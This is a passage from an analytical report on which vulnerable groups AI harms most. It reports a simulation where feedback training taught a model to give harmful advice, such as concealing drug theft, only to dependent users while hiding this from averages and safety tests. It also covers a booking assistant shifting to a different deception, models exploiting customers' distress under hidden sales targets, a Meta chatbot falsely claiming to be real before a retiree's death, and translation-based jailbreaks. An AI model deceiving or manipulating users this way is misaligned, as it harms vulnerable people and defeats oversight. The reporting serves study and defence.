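After several rounds, the model encouraged dependent users to do harmful things while still giving other users good advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medicine from work to sell. The model called the idea clever and advised keeping an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

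The model learned this even when only 2% of the users were dependent. Nor did it need a profile that described them as gullible. In one variation, dependent users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell the groups apart by colour. In another, the two groups had identical profiles, so the model had to identify the dependent users from the conversation. It then gave harmful replies to 75% of the dependent users and 20% of the others. Half of the users in that variation were dependent, so the figures would probably differ if dependent users were rare.

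The simulation didn't model low digital literacy directly, but the colour experiment suggests that a model could use any trait that correlates with approval of bad advice as a signal of whom to mislead. If people who know little about AI approve of flattering answers more often, their spelling or their questions could become that signal. Tully and colleagues found that such people are keener to use AI, which makes this plausible, but nobody has tested whether they also rate bad advice more highly.

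Two safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But in a separate test with a booking assistant whose bookings always failed, this filter only changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped claiming that the booking had succeeded and began talking people out of wanting it.

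The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The "users" were language models following instructions, and real people might reward bad advice less consistently. The largest model tested was also small by current standards.

### Why an average hides the harm

Suppose 10,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and 200 of them (2%) are dependent on it. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern that Williams and colleagues found.

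| | 200 dependent users | 9,800 other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful replies after training | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Average rating before training | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Average rating after training | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Harmful replies to dependent users rise from two to 180, but the overall rate rises by less than two percentage points. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find about three harmful replies instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. The average rating also goes up slightly, so the company would think the new version was better.

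Standard safety tests may reveal even less of the problem, because they use fixed questions that give no sign that the user is dependent. When 2% of the simulated users were dependent, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and offensive language. A company could find the problem by separately checking how the model treats dependent users, but it would first have to identify them.

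### Chatbots with something to sell

Newer models can also treat vulnerable people differently without special training, if a company gives them a sales target. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards the option the model would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time without the instructions, but with them it mentioned the customer's money problems as a reason to take the voucher.

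The researchers sent each model pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, which might say that money was tight in one message and not an issue in the other. They measured how much more often the model used that sentence to push its target when the customer was vulnerable. For nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money problems and 6.7 for anxiety. For the newest Gemini model, it was about 20 points for both. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money problems.

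Lack of knowledge gave a different result. The open models turned a customer's statement that they did not understand "how these things work" into a sales argument 3.4 points less often than the opposite statement, perhaps because they flattered customers who claimed to be knowledgeable. This is some evidence against the literacy explanation, but people who know little are not necessarily safe. They may be more likely to follow the advice, and Jiang and colleagues tested only what the models wrote. Akbulut and colleagues found in their experiments with people that a chatbot that manipulates more does not necessarily persuade more.

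Models can avoid this behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit users with money problems than users without them, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden target in at most 2.1% of its replies.

### What is known about chatbots in public use

Some of the conditions in the Williams experiment also exist outside the laboratory. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). But there is no public evidence that a chatbot in general use has learned to pick out dependent people, rather than flatter everyone. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would need the company's conversation records to find out.

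The best-documented case of harm to a vulnerable adult involves a chatbot that seems to have treated everybody alike.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia test. In March 2025 he began exchanging Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the conversation from a transcript his family provided.

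Wongbandue's first message was the letter T. The chatbot flirted with him from then on, although he never asked for romance. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. He asked several times whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL", then gave him an address in New York and a door code. On 25 March he hurried out in the dark to catch a train there, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

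Wongbandue's illness, along with a chatbot that falsely told him it was real, is a more likely explanation for what happened than a general lack of education. He had a degree in electrical engineering and often used Facebook to talk to friends in Thailand. It was sensible to ask whether the chatbot was real, but he asked the chatbot itself rather than someone who would have told him the truth.

His family knew something was wrong. His wife suspected a robbery, hid his phone and got him to talk to their daughter, and their son called the police, who said they could not stop him. Nobody looked at the messages until the next day, when the daughter recognised the chatbot at once. His wife did not know what "an AI" was. AI literacy in the family might have helped if somebody had seen the conversation earlier, though he might have gone anyway.

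Meta had put a warning at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. Meta also showed "AI" in small type under the chatbot's name. The name also had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. Its internal rules, more than 200 pages long, did not forbid chatbots from saying they were human or suggesting meeting in person. The rules had also allowed romantic conversations with children, but Meta removed that provision after Reuters asked about it. When Horwitz's article appeared in August 2025, the rules still allowed chatbots to give false information and to engage in romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, the same chatbot invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in New York.

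The chatbot made similar offers to the reporter, who was healthy and knew what it was, which suggests that it had not singled out Wongbandue because he was ill. In terms of the formula for expected harm, the two people faced the same attempt but differed in susceptibility. An experiment like that of Poole-Dayan and colleagues would find nothing wrong with a chatbot that treats all its users the same way.

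By August 2025, the American states of New York and Maine had passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. Under New York's law, the chatbot must say so at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Since January 2026, California has required such a notice from companion chatbots if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were human. That standard might not protect people like Wongbandue, since a court might decide that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI". Disclosure also works badly if the chatbot then claims to be human. Forbidding such claims would protect people who miss or forget the notice.

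### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI that exploit vulnerable people. The ban applies if all of the following are true:

- The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or its effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.
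- This causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to exploit anybody, because the effect is enough to break the ban.

Low digital literacy is not on the list. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, mention it as something that often accompanies social and economic disadvantage. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. On the Commission's reading, a chatbot could break the ban by exploiting the weak digital skills of a very poor person, or of an elderly person who struggles with technology because of age. The ban would probably not protect a comfortably off 45-year-old whose skills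 were just as weak.

Under the guidelines, loneliness also does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. That would leave out many of the dependent users in the Williams simulation. Article 5(1)(a) may still protect them, because it bans harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the victim is. But a regulator would then have to show that the system used such a technique and that it seriously impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

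The law probably does not cover poorer answers to less educated users, because a wrong answer about science does not exploit anybody. The airline customer's money problems might count as an economic situation, since the guidelines include people with too much debt, but losing $270 on a voucher may not be significant harm. Wongbandue lived outside the EU, but if the same thing happened there, his age and impairment would fit the list and his death would clearly be significant harm. Meta could still argue that a chatbot that flirts with everyone does not exploit any particular vulnerability, and the article's wording does not settle that.

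Outsiders can detect some of these cases. Jiang and colleagues trained programs that recognised exploitative sales pitches with 83% accuracy from a customer's message and the chatbot's reply. The programs missed more of these pitches when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathy and exploitation use similar words. When the company had told the chatbot to hide its target, the programs could barely distinguish pitches the company had instructed from those the model produced on its own. This matters less under Article 5(1)(b) because it does not require intent.

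## Who is likely to be harmed most as AI improves

AI makes attempts to deceive people cheaper and more convincing, so it mainly increases how often people are targeted and how likely they are to be fooled. It has much less effect on how much they have to lose or whether a bank refunds them. Older people with savings will therefore probably lose the most money, while first-time users in poorer countries will probably lose the largest share of what they have.

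### Who uses AI

People who use chatbots a lot see more of their errors and flattery, but they can also ask a chatbot whether a message looks like a scam. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever used a chatbot. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) counts people who had used generative AI in the past three months, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates use among people of working age.

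| Source | Higher use | Lower use |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, by age | 18–29: 66% | 65 and over: 23% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, by income | Upper: 66% | Lower: 41% |
| Eurostat, by education | High: 49% | Little or none: 22% |
| Eurostat, by EU country | Denmark: 48% | Romania: 18% |
| Microsoft, by world region | Global North: 27.5% | Global South: 15.4% |

The sources measure different things, so figures can be compared only within a row. For example, Microsoft puts use in the United States at 31.3%, while Gottfried and colleagues put it at 49%.

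AI use varies more by age than by education or income. Across its member countries, the OECD (2026) found a gap of 53.6 percentage points by age, compared with about 21 points by education and by income. But older people are starting to catch up. The appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that ChatGPT use among Americans aged 65 and over rose from 10% to 19% in a year, while use among those under 30 rose only from 58% to 61%.

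People who don't use generative AI rarely give lack of skill as their main reason. Among Europeans who had not used it, 64% said they didn't need it and 14% were unsure how to use it. Avoiding generative AI does not protect anyone from fraudsters who use it, since they can call any telephone with a cloned voice.

### The projection by group

The table gives the stage that AI seems likely to change most for each group.

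| Group | Stage AI changes most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Older people with savings | Susceptibility | Strong on the size of losses, weak on AI's part in them |
| People with cognitive impairment | Exposure | Weak: small numbers and individual cases |
| First-time users in poorer countries | Exposure | Good on present losses, none on AI's part in them |
| Migrants and speakers of less-served languages | Exposure | Good on weaker safeguards, very weak on losses |
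| Confident heavy users | Exposure, to chatbots more than to fraudsters | Good on use, weak on harm |

### Older people and people with dementia

Fraudsters could profit from targeting older people with savings long before AI. In the earlier example, a fraudster without AI had to take more than $400 from each victim to make a profit, and older Americans' median loss is well above that. Making victims cheaper to approach should therefore increase this group's exposure to fraud less than it increases poorer people's.

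AI is more likely to fool older people, for instance with generated faces. But the FBI's figures show little sign so far that AI has shifted losses towards them.

For people with dementia, susceptibility has less room to rise than contact with those who might exploit them. In the Chicago experiment, 15 of the 19 people with dementia who spoke to the fictitious agency went along with it. If all 19 had, the rate would have risen by about a quarter. Another 63 people with dementia never spoke to the agency, and if they had all answered the phone, the number of conversations would have more than quadrupled. Software can keep calling at almost no cost, perhaps imitating a son's voice, and a companion chatbot is available at any hour.

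This projection is based on evidence from 19 people in one city and on cases such as the death of Thongbue Wongbandue. Nobody seems to have tested AI-driven calls on people with dementia.

### First-time users and speakers of less-served languages

AI could make it profitable to send personal scam messages to people with little money. At the costs in that example, the median fraud losses in Kenya and Uganda, about $20, are far too small to pay for messages written by a person, but would leave a large profit if AI wrote them. But fraudsters were already reaching most of the Kenyan users surveyed, so AI may increase the number of attempts per person more than the number of people reached.

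The surveys in these countries do not show how much of the fraud involved AI, so the forecast that exposure will rise depends on the argument about cost.

Some people were protected from foreign fraudsters because the fraudsters wrote their language badly. AI translation weakens that protection, which remains strongest in low-resource languages such as Yorùbá. These languages have little text for training AI, so models still make more mistakes when writing them.

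The safeguards are weaker in these languages too. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, finds that this training works less well the less text there is in a language. *LSR* (2026) reports that nobody had published a systematic safety test of Yorùbá, Hausa or Igbo, three major languages of West Africa. But in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals.

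Weak safeguards in one language can hurt people who don't speak it. A fraudster can use that language to request text the model would refuse to write in English, then translate the result. Speakers of the language may also get unsafe advice when they use it to ask for help.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested programs that flag answers a model has probably made up, in five languages including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply outside English, but the programs' ability to catch errors usually fell much less. A company could therefore warn people using other languages about doubtful answers before it improves the answers.

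Scam detection in these languages has had little testing. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, note that research on scam calls has covered almost only English and other well-resourced languages. They tested seven models on 100 Turkish conversations. The models did better with transcripts than with audio, and software-made transcripts worked about as well as ones a native speaker had corrected. That is encouraging for languages with good speech recognition, but many of the smallest lack it.

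Sending money home might add to migrants' risk. Oluwasanya found no clear link, but the survey was too small and its measure of vulnerability too flawed to rule one out.

### Confident heavy users

About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, and 4% use one almost constantly. About three in ten adults under 30 are very or extremely confident using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. One in five adults under 30 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

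People who use a chatbot heavily are likely to get more misleading advice from it, even if it is usually reliable. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously misleading advice in one conversation in 1,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day would get such advice nearly four times a year, while someone who has one a week would get it about once in 19 years.

It is unclear whether confidence also makes people more likely to follow bad advice, because the flood-barrier experiment had no right answer. Young heavy users tend to have less money to lose than older people, so AI may harm them more through bad decisions about health, work or relationships, which fraud statistics leave out.

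### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Group A resembles people in a rich country with good bank protection, and Group B resembles first-time users in a poor country. In the last two columns, AI exposes both groups to the same number of deception attempts and makes them equally easy to fool.

| | A before | B before | A with AI | B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $40,000 | $3,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 |
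| Attempts a year | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss per success | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Share refunded | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 | $36 | $100 | $90 |
| Loss as a share of income | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.25% | 3% |

Even when the two groups are equally susceptible, they are not harmed equally. A person in Group B still loses 12 times as large a share of income as a person in Group A. But A's expected loss has grown fivefold and B's by two and a half times, so A now loses slightly more in dollars. Which group is harmed more therefore depends on whether harm is measured in dollars or as a share of income.

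Before AI, B's loss as a share of income was 24 times A's. B's higher chance of being fooled accounts for a factor of five. The remaining factor of 4.8 comes from the other stages:

*4.5 (less refunded) × 2.67 (larger loss relative to income) × 0.4 (fewer attempts) = 4.8*

With AI, the factor of five disappears and B's advantage of meeting fewer attempts disappears with it, which leaves 4.5 × 2.67 = 12.

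Refunding Group B's losses at Group A's rate of 80% would cut Group B's expected loss from $90 to $20. Reducing Group B's chance of being fooled to 0.1% would cut it to $18. With these figures, better refunds would help Group B nearly as much as a fivefold fall in susceptibility, which is far larger than any training course has shown.

### Three futures

How much digital literacy will matter depends on whether people can still spot fakes and whether software does it for them. The next table applies the same invented example to three possible futures. In all three, each person faces 100 attempts a year. The third future, in which an AI assistant blocks 90% of the attempts, has two versions.

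| Future | A's yearly loss | B's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes stay detectable and A's skill still protects | $20 (0.05%) | $90 (3%) |
| Nobody can detect fakes | $100 (0.25%) | $90 (3%) |
| Only A has a good AI assistant | $10 (0.025%) | $90 (3%) |
| Both groups have one | $10 (0.025%) | $9 (0.3%) |

In the first future, skilled people continue to recognise fakes that others miss. AI still harms Group B by increasing the number of attempts to deceive it, so teaching people to detect fakes would remain worthwhile. This future already looks doubtful for fake voices, since technical skill helped only a little in the online game.

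In the second future, the gap in detection closes because skilled people lose their advantage, which doesn't help anyone else. Group B would probably also become somewhat easier to fool, although the example leaves its rate unchanged. Harm then depends on whether people check requests by another route, how much they have saved and whether they get refunds. Some of the least skilled people could protect themselves against impersonation as well as anybody by calling back, but that wouldn't protect them against investment fraud.

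In the third future, a phone or an AI assistant screens calls and messages for its owner. Some phones have begun to do this. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Majik, an IT professional in California who took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. Majik understood how such scams worked but found the call convincing until his phone warned him that it might be a scam. Google chose the story to promote its product, but it shows how a warning can help someone who knows about scams and is still fooled.

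### Who has protection on their phone

Google's call warnings mostly reach owners of certain phones. They work on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on selected Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). When Google brought the feature to India in November 2025, it covered only Pixels. More than 95% of India's smartphones run Android, but premium models are a small part of the market, according to Lacsina in *Google ramps up AI scam protection in India*.

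The owner also has to turn the warnings on, since they are off by default and have to be found in the phone app's settings, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. Digital literacy could therefore still matter in the third future, because it could determine who sets up the protection. A relative or a shop assistant could do it once for somebody who can't. Turning the warnings on by default would remove the problem, but would be worse for people who do not want software analysing their calls.

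Google's warnings about text messages are more widely available. By early 2026 they covered more than 20 countries, in languages including Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish, and they have since started to roll out in India and Japan. But only the latest expensive phones in the United States, Canada and Britain had the stronger model, which Google says is better at detecting romance and job scams that develop slowly.

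Other protections reach cheaper phones. A Google feature now available worldwide on Android 12 and later detects callers impersonating someone in the owner's contacts, and has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June 2026. Android also stops people from changing certain security settings during a call with an unknown number, which protects even those who believe the caller. In October, Google announced scam alerts for chat notifications on many more Android phones around the world, according to *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026).

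The quality of the screening also varies. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model on its newer phones did better than those on older ones. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) compared nine language models and found that larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. However, better instructions improved the small models substantially, so a cheap phone does not have to have a poor filter.

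Even good models have trouble detecting the scams that cost victims the most. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that language models often caught messages with a fraudulent link, such as a fake delivery notice, but struggled with scams that start with a harmless-looking message and develop through replies. The models also raised many false alarms. Investment and romance frauds usually work through long conversations, so a filter could block most scam attempts and still prevent much less than 90% of the losses.

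Optional tools may also mostly protect people who are already fairly safe. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, participants who were better at spotting scams tended to find the AI's help more useful.

### Whether wealth matters more than literacy

Fraudsters want money, so they may choose targets more by wealth than by digital literacy. Several findings support this objection. Educated Ugandans reported more fraud than others, advanced users of digital finance in Kenya had lost more than basic users, and American losses rise with each decade of age, much as savings do. If the objection is right, efforts to improve digital literacy among the poor are aimed at people whom fraudsters mostly leave alone.

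Wealth largely explains who loses the most dollars, and AI is unlikely to change that. But wealth explains much less about whether a given attempt succeeds. In China, people with low incomes and little education encountered less fraud but seemed to fall for it more often when they did. The Ghanaian experiment gives stronger evidence, because giving customers information about fees and reporting sharply reduced overcharging without their needing to become richer.

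AI also weakens the objection by making people with little money worth approaching. In the invented example, Group B's low income was associated with fewer fraud attempts only before AI arrived. The objection would be as strong as before if human labour remained the main cost of fraud, for instance because victims would not send money until they had met somebody in person.

Researchers could send the same harmless imitation scams to people whose savings and digital skills they had already measured. This would separate the effects of skill and wealth on who falls for a scam. To learn whom fraudsters target, they would also need phone companies' or platforms' records of the real attempts that reached the same people.
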